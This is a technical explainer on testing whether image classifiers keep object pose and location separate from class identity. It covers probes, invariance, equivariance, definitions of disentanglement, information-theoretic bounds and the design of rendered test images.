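# Testing whether an image classifier separates object pose and location from class identity

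## What nuisance variation is and what it means to disentangle it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as car or plane. The category it has to name is the class identity. Most classifiers today are artificial neural networks trained on large sets of labelled images. A picture of a car has the same correct label whichever way the car faces, wherever it is in the frame, however far away it is and whatever the lighting, although changing any of these can change nearly every pixel. Researchers use the term nuisance variables for properties that change the image but not its correct label.

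A network that recognises a car from every side may have discarded the car's orientation, kept it in a form that another program could easily extract, or kept it thoroughly mixed with the class. Even perfect accuracy is compatible with all three, so researchers examine the values the network computes internally. They preferably use images rendered from 3D models, because they then know the object's location and pose (its orientation relative to the camera) exactly.

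### An image as a function of class and nuisance

An image is x = f(c, g), where c is the class of the object in it, g is the list of nuisance values (orientation, position, distance and lighting), and f is the process that makes the picture, whether a renderer or a real camera. The classifier has to recover c from x without access to g.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, gave this idea a statistical form. They define a nuisance for a task as something that affects the image but is statistically independent of the answer, so knowing it does not help in guessing the answer. They proved that for any data with discrete labels, some such variable exists that, together with the label, determines the image completely. Any such data can therefore be written as x = f(c, g), but the variable g need not be an angle, a distance or anything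 else a person would recognise. Pose, in turn, does not always meet the definition of a nuisance. In ordinary photographs planes often appear from below and cars seldom do, so knowing the pose helps in guessing the class.

Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the task. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) gives the example of a program that reads facial expressions, which doesn't need the person's identity even though identity may dominate the pixels. In face recognition, the expression is the nuisance. Similarly, pose is a nuisance when a program sorts pictures of mugs from pictures of bowls, but a robot hand needs the mug's pose to grip it. In *CouCE* (2026), a study of image retrieval, pose hurt the results when a picture of a curled-up cat scored highest against reference points dominated by other curled-up animals, including dogs. Pose may still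 be worth keeping. *Representation Learning* (2012) recommends separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little as is practical, because one rarely knows in advance which variations later tasks will need.

### Layers, activations and probes

The network receives an image as an array of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers. A layer computes many weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are called the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its inputs. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the score of the correct class rises.

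The representation of an image x at a given layer, written h(x), is the list of activations the layer produces for that image. Each position in the list is a unit. A layer with 2,000 units represents each image as a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, and most of the terms below describe how those points are arranged.

To find out what a representation contains, researchers freeze the network's weights and train a much simpler predictor, called a probe, on its activations. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A property is linearly decodable when a linear probe predicts it more accurately than stated baselines on images not used to fit the probe. One baseline is guessing the most common value. A harder one to beat is the same probe trained on the same architecture with random weights, because even an untrained network preserves much of the information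 in the pixels.

### Invariant, equivariant, factorised, entangled

A representation is invariant to a nuisance variable when it stays the same, or nearly so, as the variable changes. For example, a layer that is invariant to orientation maps front and side views of the same car to the same point.

It is equivariant when it changes, but by a predictable rule that is the same for every image. Let T be a change in the nuisance variables, say a quarter turn to the left. Equivariance means that there is a single map M for which

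h(f(c, Tg)) ≈ M h(f(c, g))

for every class and every starting pose. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, defined the property for flips and warps of a flat image and added that M should be simple, for example linear. Without that requirement the definition is nearly empty. Wherever no two images share a representation, one can always work back from the activations to the image, transform the image and run the network again, and the whole detour counts as a map. Invariance is the special case in which M leaves everything as it was. A turn in three dimensions needs the version with g, because it brings a hidden side of the object into view and so is not a transformation of the flat image at all.

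In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) passed all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels through a filter that measures differences in brightness along one axis. Rotating an image by a half turn reverses the sign of the filter's responses, so the old output determines the new one exactly, and their measure of mutual dependence between the two was 1, its maximum. For a quarter turn it was only 0.195, because differences along one axis do not determine the differences along the other.

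Equivariance concerns what a nuisance does to the representation as a whole. Whether it gets in the way of the class is a further question, and here it helps to split the representation into parts:

h(c, g) = m + a(c) + b(g) + d(c, g)

The term m is the average over all images, a(c) is the average shift due to the class, b(g) is the average shift due to the nuisance, and d(c, g) is the remainder. The representation is factorised when class and nuisance are both present, d is negligible, and the a-shifts are at right angles to the b-shifts. It is entangled when the two sets of shifts share directions or when d is large, which means that turning a car has a different effect from turning a plane.

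*Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) describes these properties geometrically and introduces scores for them. All images of one class form a cloud of points. In an invariant code, the cloud is a compact ball. In a factorised code, it is a long cylinder at right angles to the directions that separate the classes, and in an entangled code, nuisance variation moves points along those directions. The paper's notion of factorisation is the looser one, since pose may move cars and planes along different paths as long as neither path runs along the class directions. A single layer can be almost invariant to lighting and factorised for position.

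### Four toy codes

The definitions are easiest to check on an example with two classes and two poses. The class c is −1 for a car and +1 for a plane, the pose p is −1 for facing left and +1 for facing right, and the four combinations are equally common. Here are four representations a layer might produce.

| Image | c alone | (c, p) | (c+p, c−p) | One unit per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
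| Car facing left | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Car facing right | −1 | (−1, +1) | (0, −2) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Plane facing left | +1 | (+1, −1) | (0, +2) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Plane facing right | +1 | (+1, +1) | (+2, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

If the code contains only c, a linear probe can decode the class, but every probe for pose will be right only half the time, so the code is invariant to pose. Earlier layers may still have had to compute the pose in order to cancel it, so this invariance does not show that the network never represented pose. A score for mixing might also indicate perfect separation, because the code contains no pose information for the class to mix with.

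The pair (c, p) has one unit for class and one for pose, and a linear probe can recover both without error. The next layer may give p a weight of zero, so the probe's success doesn't imply that the classifier relies on pose. Pose is also still present here even though class is perfectly readable, so we can't infer from readable class that pose has been removed.

The rotated pair (c+p, c−p) is as factorised as the plain pair, since it is the plain pair rotated by 45 degrees, stretched and reflected. Half the sum of the units is exactly c, and half their difference is exactly p. Changing the class moves the point by (2, 2), changing the pose moves it by (2, −2), and these directions are perpendicular. Anyone who studies the units one at a time will still call the code entangled, because neither unit represents class or pose by itself. A value of 0 on the first unit can mean a car facing right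 or a plane facing left, and a threshold on that unit gives the correct class for only three images out of four.

The last code, which engineers call one-hot, is the most misleading. It is entangled, because turning a car moves activity between two units that turning a plane never changes, but several of its properties suggest otherwise. A linear probe reads the class without errors by adding the last two units, and the pose by adding the second and the fourth. The average shift due to class is at right angles to the average shift due to pose. The code is even equivariant, because turning the object in any image swaps the first unit with the second and the third with the fourth. However, a linear probe can read any of the sixteen ways of sorting these four images into two groups, including the useless grouping "car facing left or plane facing right", so its success with pose shows only that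 the four images have distinct codes.

Researchers can detect the one-hot code with a transfer test, in which they fit a probe under some conditions and score it under others. If they fit a probe for pose on cars alone, using the smallest weights that work, it will put −1 on the first unit and +1 on the second. Its weighted sum will then be zero for every plane, so it will predict their pose no better than chance. The same procedure on (c, p) or on the rotated pair gives a probe that works on planes without refitting. Many layers are large enough to hold a one-hot code, since ten classes in 36 orientations would take 360 units.

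### One word for several properties

The word "disentangled" has no settled meaning, and its definitions disagree about which of the toy codes qualify. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) calls a representation disentangled if a simple transformation, such as a linear one, recovers the underlying factors, ideally from only a few of the representation's elements. Every code in the table except c alone meets the linear part of that criterion. Achille and Soatto use the word to mean that the units are statistically independent. The pair (c, p) meets this definition, but its rotated version does not. The rotated units carry 1.5 bits of information each but only 2 bits together, and the 1 bit by which their sum exceeds the joint total measures their dependence. The code c alone also qualifies, because it has only one unit.

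Some papers use "disentanglement" to mean geometric separation. *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (2026) examines how a visual disturbance shifts a model's features, and proposes measuring disentanglement as the share of that shift that is orthogonal to normal variation.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, compared competing definitions and settled on two requirements: each component of the code should depend on only one factor (modularity), and the factors should be recoverable from the code (explicitness). Both are needed. A code that maps every image to the same constant is perfectly modular but useless, since no factor can be recovered from it. Rotating a code that meets both requirements keeps it perfectly explicit, but it becomes entangled in their terms because its components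 now mix factors.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, take the opposite view of rotation. They require independent subspaces, each of which responds to only one kind of change in the world, and they accept any choice of axes. The rotated pair meets this definition, with the two diagonals as its subspaces. The one-hot code fails because one direction in it responds to both class and pose. Under their definition, no representation can give each axis of an object's rotation its own subspace, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from the same turns in the reverse order. Orientation in three dimensions therefore has to be separated from class as one block.

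The disagreement over rotation matters less for a classifier than it might elsewhere. Single-purpose units are convenient for someone who wants to delete a factor by deleting a unit, but the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums and can undo a rotation without extra computation, so subspaces are the natural thing to test. From here on, "disentangled" without a qualifier means that class and nuisance are both linearly decodable, that they are factorised, and that probes for them transfer to conditions they were not fitted on. Of the toy codes, only (c, p) and its rotated version meet this definition.

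### Information can only fall, while access to it can rise

One might expect a network to gather information about pose as it processes an image, layer by layer. It cannot. Mutual information measures, in bits, how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and in the toy world a code can carry at most 1 bit about the pose. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with anything else. For layers h₁ to h_L, each computed from the one before,

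I(g; x) ≥ I(g; h₁) ≥ I(g; h₂) ≥ … ≥ I(g; h_L).

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains why in elementary terms. Mutual information depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so renaming outcomes one to one leaves it unchanged, and merging them cannot raise it. Converting any of the last three toy codes into another only renames outcomes, so all three carry the full bit about pose. Converting one of them into c merges the two poses, and no later layer computed from c can recover the bit. Achille and Soatto note that in architectures with skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers, the individual layers need not form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, although the larger blocks still do.

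Unlike information, linear decodability can increase from one layer to the next. Suppose an early layer produces the pair (c, q), where q is the product of c and p. The images that face right then sit at (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), which are opposite corners of a square, and the images that face left sit at the other two corners. No straight line separates the two poses, so the best threshold classifies three of the four images correctly, and a least-squares probe gives both coordinates zero weight. Now let the next layer have four units, each computing one of the sums ±c ± q − 1 and replacing negative results with zero. Exactly one unit is active for each image, which is the one-hot code, and a linear probe can read the pose from it perfectly. Another round of weighted sums turns this code into (c, p), and the pose information stays at 1 bit throughout.

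*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) made this contrast precise. It defines information relative to a family of allowed predictors, as the amount that seeing the data improves the best prediction the family can make. If every predictor is allowed, this equals ordinary mutual information. If only linear predictors with a fixed spread of error are allowed, it equals the variance in the target that a linear regression explains, which goes from 0 to 1 in the example above. In the paper's own example, decrypting a message does not increase its mutual information with the sender's plans, but it greatly increases the usable information for a reader who cannot break the cipher.

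A probe score for pose that rises from layer to layer therefore shows that pose has become easier to read, even though the total information about it may have shrunk. A falling score is ambiguous, because the pose information may be gone or may be encoded in a form that a weighted sum cannot read. Schlesinger and colleagues deliberately produced the second case by relabelling a filter's outputs one to one, which preserves all the information. A similarity score based on geometry dropped almost to the level of randomly shuffled pairs, while the mutual information stayed at its maximum. Measuring mutual information directly would remove the ambiguity, but nobody can estimate it reliably for thousands of continuous activations.

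### Untangling object manifolds

The idea that recognition depends on the format of information comes from neuroscience. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, asked why the brain needs several stages of processing to recognise a face when the eye has already captured all the information required. They treated the activity of the roughly one million nerve fibres leaving the eye as a point in a space of a million dimensions. As a face turns, moves or comes closer, its point moves over a curved surface, which they called the object's manifold. Another face has its own manifold. In a good representation, a plane can separate the two manifolds, so a linear readout, which a single neuron could implement, can tell the faces apart.

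No such plane exists in the eye's representation. DiCarlo and Cox generated images of two model faces, 120 by 120 pixels each, under mild changes of pose, position, size and lighting, and found the manifolds folded into each other like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The manifolds do not touch, so the information about identity is all present but, in their phrase, "badly formatted". On this account, the visual system's task is to untangle the manifolds stage by stage until a plane can separate them, and linear classifiers are the natural way to measure its progress.

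DiCarlo and Cox described two ways untangling can end. The manifold of each face may collapse to a single point, as in the toy code c, which makes identity easy to read but loses pose. Or the manifolds may become parallel flat sheets, as in (c, p), so that one plane separates the faces and another direction gives the pose of either. DiCarlo and Cox argued that the inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway, produces flattened manifolds. They based this partly on experiments in which linear classifiers could name an object's category from some 200 neurons there despite changes in position and size. More powerful classifiers did not do substantially better, and linear classifiers failed when given a simulated early visual area of equal size.

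That result shows that categories become separable, but they can be separable whether their manifolds are flat or collapsed. They based their case for flat manifolds on the limited tolerance of single neurons to changes such as position, and on a simulation of 500 neurons with response curves chosen to be suitable. They acknowledged that they did not know how to produce such responses from real images. Researchers can now look for flattened manifolds directly in networks trained on photographs, but if the training signal consists only of class labels, collapsed manifolds satisfy it equally well.

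## Why a network trained only on class labels might encode pose

Training on class labels alone does not reward a classifier for encoding which way a car faces. Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2015), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Deep Learning*, argued that the classifier will still learn about pose, because its layers in effect search for the combination of class and pose that best explains the image. Achille and Soatto used information theory to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the less a representation retains beyond what the class requires, the less it can contain about pose. Both arguments depend on assumptions that ordinary training may not satisfy.

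### An image as a template plus noise

Patel and colleagues start from the equation x = f(c, g) and add noise:

x = μ(c, g) + noise

The template μ(c, g) is the clean picture of class c under nuisance g, such as a graphics engine might produce. Class and nuisance are drawn independently from finite lists, and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same variance σ² in every pixel. Independence is assumed for convenience, and according to the paper, g can depend on c in practice.

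A classifier based on this model must choose a class without being given g. The standard method adds up each class's probabilities over all values of g and picks the class with the highest total. Patel and colleagues instead pick the single most probable pair (c, g) and return its class. The two methods can disagree. Suppose the probabilities for a blurry image are 0.3 for a car facing left, 0.3 for a car facing right and 0.4 for a plane facing left. The standard method returns "car", with a total of 0.6, while the most probable pair gives "plane". As the noise shrinks, one pair gets nearly all the probability and the disagreement disappears, which is why the paper restricts its argument to images with little noise.

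### From the maximum to the layers of a network

With Gaussian noise, the log-probability of a pair falls with the squared distance between the image and the template. One term of the expanded square depends only on the image, so it is the same for every pair and drops out of the comparison. A weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant remains:

score(c, g) = w(c, g) · x + b(c, g)

where w = μ/σ² and b = −‖μ‖²/(2σ²) + ln p(c)p(g). The dot stands for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products, so the score measures how well the image matches the template. The classifier takes the highest score over g for each class, then chooses the class with the highest result.

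If g is the position of the object, this calculation becomes a convolution followed by max pooling. Matching an image against a shifted template gives the same score as shifting the image the other way and matching it against the original template. A convolutional layer can therefore apply the same weights at every position. Max pooling then keeps only the highest score among neighbouring positions. Patel and colleagues get rectification, which replaces negative values with zero, by adding a switch that is 1 when the template appears in a patch of the image and 0 when it does not. An absent template scores zero, so the maximum over the switch is the larger of the score and zero.

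A single layer of this kind would need a template for every combination of class and nuisance. With ten classes, 36 orientations, 100 positions, ten distances and ten lighting conditions, that makes 3.6 million templates, each as large as the image. The deep version of the model avoids this by drawing the image in stages, from coarse to fine. For a face, the top stage fixes the identity, overall location and pose, the next might add an eye and whether it is open, and later stages add details such as the length of the eyelashes. Each stage has its own nuisance variable and its own linear map Λ:

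μ(c, g) = Λ₁(g₁) Λ₂(g₂) … Λ_L(g_L) μ(c)

Classification runs through the stages in reverse. For a positive number a, the larger of ab and ab′ is a times the larger of b and b′. If the partly drawn templates contain no negative numbers, this rule splits the search over all combinations into one search per stage. The first search matches the image against the finest details and keeps the best scores. The next search uses those scores as its input image. Each search amounts to one layer of convolution, rectification and max pooling.

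The weights in this construction have to equal the templates divided by σ², whereas the weights of a real network are free. Patel and colleagues close the gap by changing the training objective. The model's own objective rewards a high probability for image and label together, and its logarithm has two parts:

ln p(c, x) = ln p(c | x) + ln p(x)

They drop the second part and the constraint that ties the weights to the templates, which leaves the ordinary objective of a classifier trained on labels.

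The result's resemblance to real networks is open to dispute. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that accepted a shorter version of the work, objected that the maximum is exact only when there is no noise, so any practical conclusion depends on whether noise is close to absent. The reviewer also noted that the derived sequence of operations does not match AlexNet, VGG or GoogLeNet, three prominent image classifiers of the time. VGG, for instance, applies several convolutions in a row before it pools.

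### The prediction and the 2015 experiment

Patel and colleagues concluded that a network trained on class labels "inevitably" learns nuisance variables. The shorter version, *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2016), makes the same prediction without that word. They suggested that researchers had overlooked this because the nuisance variables are hidden inside the max-pooling units, which both learn and remove them.

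To test the prediction, the researchers trained a five-layer maxout network on rendered images. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and outputs the largest. Each set of weights acts as a template, and the templates need not be shifted copies of one another. After training, the researchers measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the object and the value of each nuisance variable from each layer's activations.

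They used two sets of images, which the paper describes as planes and naturalistic objects. For both sets, they plotted the accuracy for object identity, slant and tilt. Slant and tilt are angles that describe how a surface is oriented in depth. They also plotted the accuracy for location, along three axes for the planes and two for the naturalistic objects. For the planes, they included a variable labelled "energy", presumably the strength of the lighting. The planes may be either aircraft or flat surfaces, because the main text lists planes among the naturalistic objects while the figure contrasts the two.

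Object accuracy rose with depth, while accuracy for the nuisance variables rose over the earlier layers and then fell. Patel and colleagues interpreted the rise in nuisance accuracy as disentangling, in which the network separates the factors into independent parameters. They interpreted the fall as marginalisation, in which the network removes the nuisance variables by taking maxima over them. Their only evidence for disentangling was linear decodability, a standard by which the one-hot toy code also counts as disentangled.

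The size of these effects is hard to judge. The results appear only as curves, without a table of accuracies, and neither version of the paper gives the number of images, the split between training and test sets, or the accuracy expected from guessing. The readouts classified variables such as location, which is continuous and must have been divided into bins. Guessing would be right half the time with two equal bins but only one time in twenty with twenty, so an accuracy of 50% could be no better than chance or far above it.

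The experiment also lacks an untrained-network baseline, a control discussed in the section on layer readouts. This weakens this prediction in particular, because the prediction is about what training adds. A layer can make a property easier to read without training, as the hand-set units in the earlier example did when they turned (c, q) into the one-hot code. Some of the rise in nuisance accuracy might therefore come from the architecture.

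Patel and colleagues also wrote that more nuisance variables required more layers to disentangle them, and they called this strong evidence that depth is necessary. But the two image sets differed in their objects as well as their nuisance variables, and they reported no comparison of deeper and shallower networks on the same images. A cleaner test would add one nuisance variable at a time to a fixed set of objects and vary the number of layers.

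The papers contain two other kinds of evidence about the model, though they bear less directly on its prediction about pose. If a class unit takes the maximum over templates for different poses, then the image that activates it most should show the object in several poses, each in a different patch. Patel and colleagues found this pattern in images that another group had computed for a network trained on photographs, with classes such as goose and limousine. This supports the idea that the network matches several views of each object, but if a unit responds equally to all of them, its output doesn't indicate which view is present.

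In 2016 they also trained the model by a method that kept its link to image generation. A five-layer version misclassified 0.89% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, compared with 0.81% for a comparable convolutional network. The model works as a classifier, but MNIST has no recorded poses, and the NIPS reviewer asked what its nuisance variables were supposed to be.

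### What survives a maximum

Later layers may not contain the pose even if a network performs exactly the search that the model describes, because a maximum passes on the best score without recording which template achieved it. For example, a network could have four templates, for a car and a plane each facing left and right, where each template matches itself with a score of 1 and the others with a score of 0. Before pooling, the scores form the one-hot toy code, from which a linear probe can read pose. Pooling over the two poses of each class leaves one unit for cars and one for planes. Every car then gives (1, 0) and every plane gives (0, 1), so a probe can no longer read pose from the scores.

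A small change to the templates restores it. Suppose a car facing left resembles a plane facing left, so their templates match with a score of 0.6, and all other scores stay the same.

| Image | Car unit after pooling | Plane unit after pooling | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car facing left | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Car facing right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plane facing left | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Plane facing right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

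The larger unit still gives the class without error, and the sum of the units now gives the pose. The two cases use the same search and differ only in the resemblance between templates. Pose is not disentangled in the second case either, because a probe fitted on cars alone would rely on the plane unit, which is 1 for a plane facing either way, so the probe could not distinguish the poses of planes.

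In the appendix to the 2016 paper, Patel and colleagues write a layer's output as a maximum and separately calculate the position that gives that maximum from the scores before pooling. The model therefore gives good reason to expect information about a nuisance, such as position, just before the maximum that removes it, and much less reason to expect it several layers later.

In the appendix, the derivation of a convolutional network covers only two nuisance variables at each location, a position with four values (upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right) and an on-off switch. Neither represents the orientation of a whole car. Patel and colleagues interpret the nuisance variable of the top stage as overall pose, but the NIPS reviewer said this interpretation needed experimental validation. The maxout network in their experiment is not restricted to shifts, but the derivation does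 not require its learned templates to correspond to poses.

Training only on labels further weakens the reason to expect a network to encode pose. The discarded term, ln p(x), rewarded the model for explaining the whole image, which requires the right pose. Without it, the objective rewards only the right class. If a network can recognise a car by its wheels from any angle, the label objective does not reward it for working out the angle.

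However, the network could still encode pose in its penultimate layer without contradicting the model. Patel and colleagues allow the model's top-level class to differ from the label used in training. One top-level class could then be "car facing left" and another "car facing right", and the network's final layer would add them together. The model is therefore compatible with several outcomes in the last layers, including the inverted U.

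### The case for invariance

Achille and Soatto's argument concerns the amount of information in a representation h, whatever operations produced it. They call h sufficient if it contains as much information about the class as the image does, so that I(h; c) = I(x; c). Among sufficient representations, h is minimal if it contains the least information about the image. For any nuisance g that is independent of the class, and any sufficient h, they proved that

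I(h; g) ≤ I(h; x) − I(x; c)

In the paper's notation, with x for the image, z for the representation, n for the nuisance and y for the class, this is I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y). Because class and nuisance are independent, information about one cannot also be information about the other. A sufficient representation must contain I(x; y) bits about the class, so only the rest of its information about the image can concern the nuisance.

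Suppose there are ten classes and 36 orientations, all combinations are equally common, and each image shows its class unambiguously. Specifying the class then takes 3.32 bits, and specifying the orientation takes 5.17. A sufficient layer keeps all 3.32 bits about class, so if it has 6 bits of information about the image, at most 2.68 can be about orientation, which is too few to identify it exactly. A minimal sufficient layer has only the 3.32 bits about class and therefore no information about orientation.

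The bound is nearly exact in the sense that some nuisance always accounts for the surplus, up to a correction that vanishes when the image determines the label. But that nuisance need not be pose. A layer with several surplus bits could have lost the orientation of the car and kept the texture of the road.

Ordinary training rewards sufficiency but does not explicitly reward minimality. The information bottleneck method addresses this by adding a penalty on I(h; x) to the objective. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) recommends this kind of approach, arguing that reducing information while retaining sufficiency is easier than building in invariance by hand. A layer with fewer units, or with random noise in its activations, may also let less information through. Achille and Soatto show that such a bottleneck lowers the upper limit on nuisance information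 if the later layer is still sufficient.

Achille and Soatto also argue that standard training favours minimality even without an added penalty. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights on small batches of images and tends to find solutions in which small changes to the weights do little harm. Such weights need less precision, so they contain less information about the training data. For a single layer with random noise in its weights and uncorrelated inputs, they proved that less information in the weights limits the sum of two quantities, the information about the image in the activations and the dependence among the units, more tightly. For several layers they proved only an upper limit, which they say may not be tight.

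The argument may not limit how much a network without noise encodes about pose. If a layer maps every image in the example to a different point, it retains all 8.49 bits, and the bound permits the full 5.17 bits about orientation. Finding pose in a layer of a trained network therefore shows that the layer is not minimal. This is evidence against the claim that training produces minimal representations, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

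### What each theory predicts for each layer

| Layers | Rendering model of Patel and colleagues | Information-theoretic account of Achille and Soatto |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Pose is hard to read linearly because it is still mixed with class | Total information about pose is at its highest |
| Middle | Pose becomes easier to read as the network separates the factors | Total information about pose is the same or lower |
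| Last | Pose becomes harder to read as maxima remove it, although some may remain | Total information about pose is zero if the layer is sufficient and minimal, and otherwise only limited by the bound |

The predictions for the early and middle layers concern different quantities, so one network can satisfy both. A probe's accuracy will fall only when the loss of information outweighs the improvement in its format. DiCarlo and Cox's untangling account also allows accuracy to follow an inverted U, with the manifolds flattening over the middle layers and collapsing near the end, so finding that curve would not distinguish between these theories.

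The last layers are more informative. If pose remains easy to read there, that would count against both complete marginalisation and minimality. Hong and colleagues reported in 2016 that pose and location became easier to read towards the top of a network trained to categorise objects. Finding that pose became harder to read would be less decisive, because a probe's score can fall for more than one reason. The most direct evidence that label training teaches a network about pose would be that pose is easier to read from a trained network than from the same layer of its untrained counterpart.

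## Designing the rendered test images

Comparing a trained network with its untrained counterpart is informative only if the probe's pose score measures pose. If most cars in the test images face left, a probe can predict their pose from their class. If an object's size in the image depends only on its distance, a probe can predict the distance from the number of pixels the object covers. Rendering the images from 3D models lets the experimenter remove or measure such cues.

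### Objects, ranges and image count

Each class needs several 3D models, because a single car model can't show whether a probe for car pose would work on another car. Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, rendered the image set 3DIEBench from 52,472 models in 55 classes of the public library ShapeNet. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, used 548 models in 117 classes for their set, TDW-117, an average of fewer than five per class.

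The next choice is which nuisance variables to change and how far. Wider ranges make the test stricter but may make it impossible. Garrido and colleagues restricted each of three rotation angles to between −90° and 90°, noting that even primates can fail to recognise unfamiliar objects under arbitrary rotations. In *EquiCaps*, Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues (2025) added changes of location to the same design to create 3DIEBench-T, keeping the shifts small enough that the object always stayed in the camera's view.

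That precaution also helps keep an object's location independent of its distance and class. If an experimenter samples locations without checking that the object fits, then discards every picture in which it is cut off, the discarded pictures will mostly show near objects at the edge of the frame. Location then depends on distance in the remaining pictures, even though the experimenter sampled the two independently. Long objects are also cut off more often than compact ones, so location depends on class too.

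Backgrounds and lighting should vary too, even if nobody intends to decode them. A plain background makes the object's outline unusually easy to find. Hong and colleagues put their rendered objects on unrelated photographs. 3DIEBench moves the light between images, because under a fixed light the shadow acts as a second outline and helps reveal the object's pose.

The number of images depends on how the experimenter combines the variables. *PUG* (2023) introduced several image sets made with a video-game engine. One of them, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of 70 animal models, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations, for a total of 215,040 images. Another, PUG: ImageNet, changes one variable at a time and has 122 images for each of its 724 models. It has 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 18 camera orientations, 18 object orientations and 7 light intensities,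 so a full grid would need about 9.1 million images per model.

Changing one variable at a time works for testing how often a classifier fails, but it produces poor data for probes. An image with an unusual background always has the standard pose, so the background is evidence about pose. Images made this way also can't show whether two nuisance variables interact. Sampling all the variables at random avoids both problems with a modest number of images. Garrido and colleagues drew 50 random settings of all the variables for each object, and adding another variable would not have required more images.

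### Why pose must be independent of class

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, divided as follows.

| Class | Facing left | Facing right |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 400 | 100 |
| Plane | 100 | 400 |

Left and right are equally common overall, so guessing is correct half the time. Suppose a layer outputs only the class, the toy code c. A pose probe can still predict "left" for every car and "right" for every plane, which is correct for 800 of the 1,000 images. The layer doesn't encode pose, but 80% accuracy against a 50% baseline looks like strong evidence that it does. The false signal has an R² of 0.36, where R² is the share of variance in the label that a regression explains.

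The untrained-network baseline doesn't fix this, because training makes class easier to read and so strengthens the false pose signal. If a probe identifies the class correctly 60% of the time in the untrained network, and its mistakes are unrelated to pose, then guessing pose from class gives the right pose in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of images. In a trained network with perfectly readable class, it gives the right pose in 80%. The 24-point difference would look as if training had taught the network about pose. A false pose score could also climb from layer to layer because class becomes more readable.

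With 250 images in each cell of the table, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. If the images already exist and are unbalanced, the experimenter can score the probe on each class separately. The probe predicts the same pose for every car, so within cars its predictions don't correlate with pose.

Nuisance variables must also be independent of each other. If the camera is always farther away when it looks from above, a probe for distance can succeed by using the viewing angle. Some dependence is unavoidable, because an object's location in the frame is roughly its sideways offset divided by its distance. If the experimenter draws offset and distance independently, distant objects will bunch near the centre of the frame. Location in the frame and location in space cannot both be independent of distance, so the experimenter has to choose the one that the probe will predict and draw it independently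 of distance.

### Turning a pose into numbers

Angles are awkward targets for a linear probe because they wrap around. A car at 359° and a car at 1° look almost identical, but their labels differ by 358, and the average label, 180°, describes a car facing the other way. The usual solution is to replace the angle θ with the pair (sin θ, cos θ), which gives the two cars the labels (−0.017, 1.000) and (0.017, 1.000). The probe predicts both numbers, and their ratio and signs determine the angle. Xie and colleagues used this method for three rotation angles, so their networks predicted six numbers.

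Three angles are a clumsy description of a full rotation in three dimensions. When the middle angle is near 90°, the other two describe nearly the same turn, so very different triples of angles can produce nearly the same picture. It is safer to measure the error on the rotation as a whole. A rotation can be written as a 3 by 3 matrix R, and the distance between two rotations is the size of the single turn that leads from one to the other:

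d(R₁, R₂) = arccos((trace(R₁ᵀR₂) − 1) / 2)

Here R₁ᵀ undoes the rotation R₁, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For example, if R₁ turns the object 30° about the vertical axis and R₂ turns it 90° about the same axis, then R₁ᵀR₂ is a 60° turn. Its trace is 1 + 2 cos 60° = 2, so the distance is arccos(1/2), or 60°.

By this distance, any fixed guess is off by 126.5° on average when orientations are spread evenly over all the possible ones, so a mean error of 90° is better than guessing. This baseline doesn't apply to 3DIEBench, because its angles cover limited ranges and drawing each angle evenly doesn't spread the orientations evenly. For such a dataset, the experimenter should calculate the error of the best fixed guess from the test labels.

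### Symmetric objects and a common front

A plain rectangular table looks the same after a half turn. If its label is 10° and a probe predicts 190°, the formula gives the maximum error of 180° for an answer that fits the picture perfectly. Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, dealt with this by calculating the distance to every pose that looks the same and keeping the smallest:

d_sym(R₁, R₂) = minₙ d(R₁, R₂Sₙ)

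The Sₙ are the rotations that leave the object's appearance unchanged, including no rotation at all. For an object such as a bottle, which looks the same after any turn about its axis, they ignored that turn and compared only the directions of the axes. Of the 125 objects in their benchmark, 58 have a rotational symmetry, including 90% of those in T-LESS, a collection of industrial parts.

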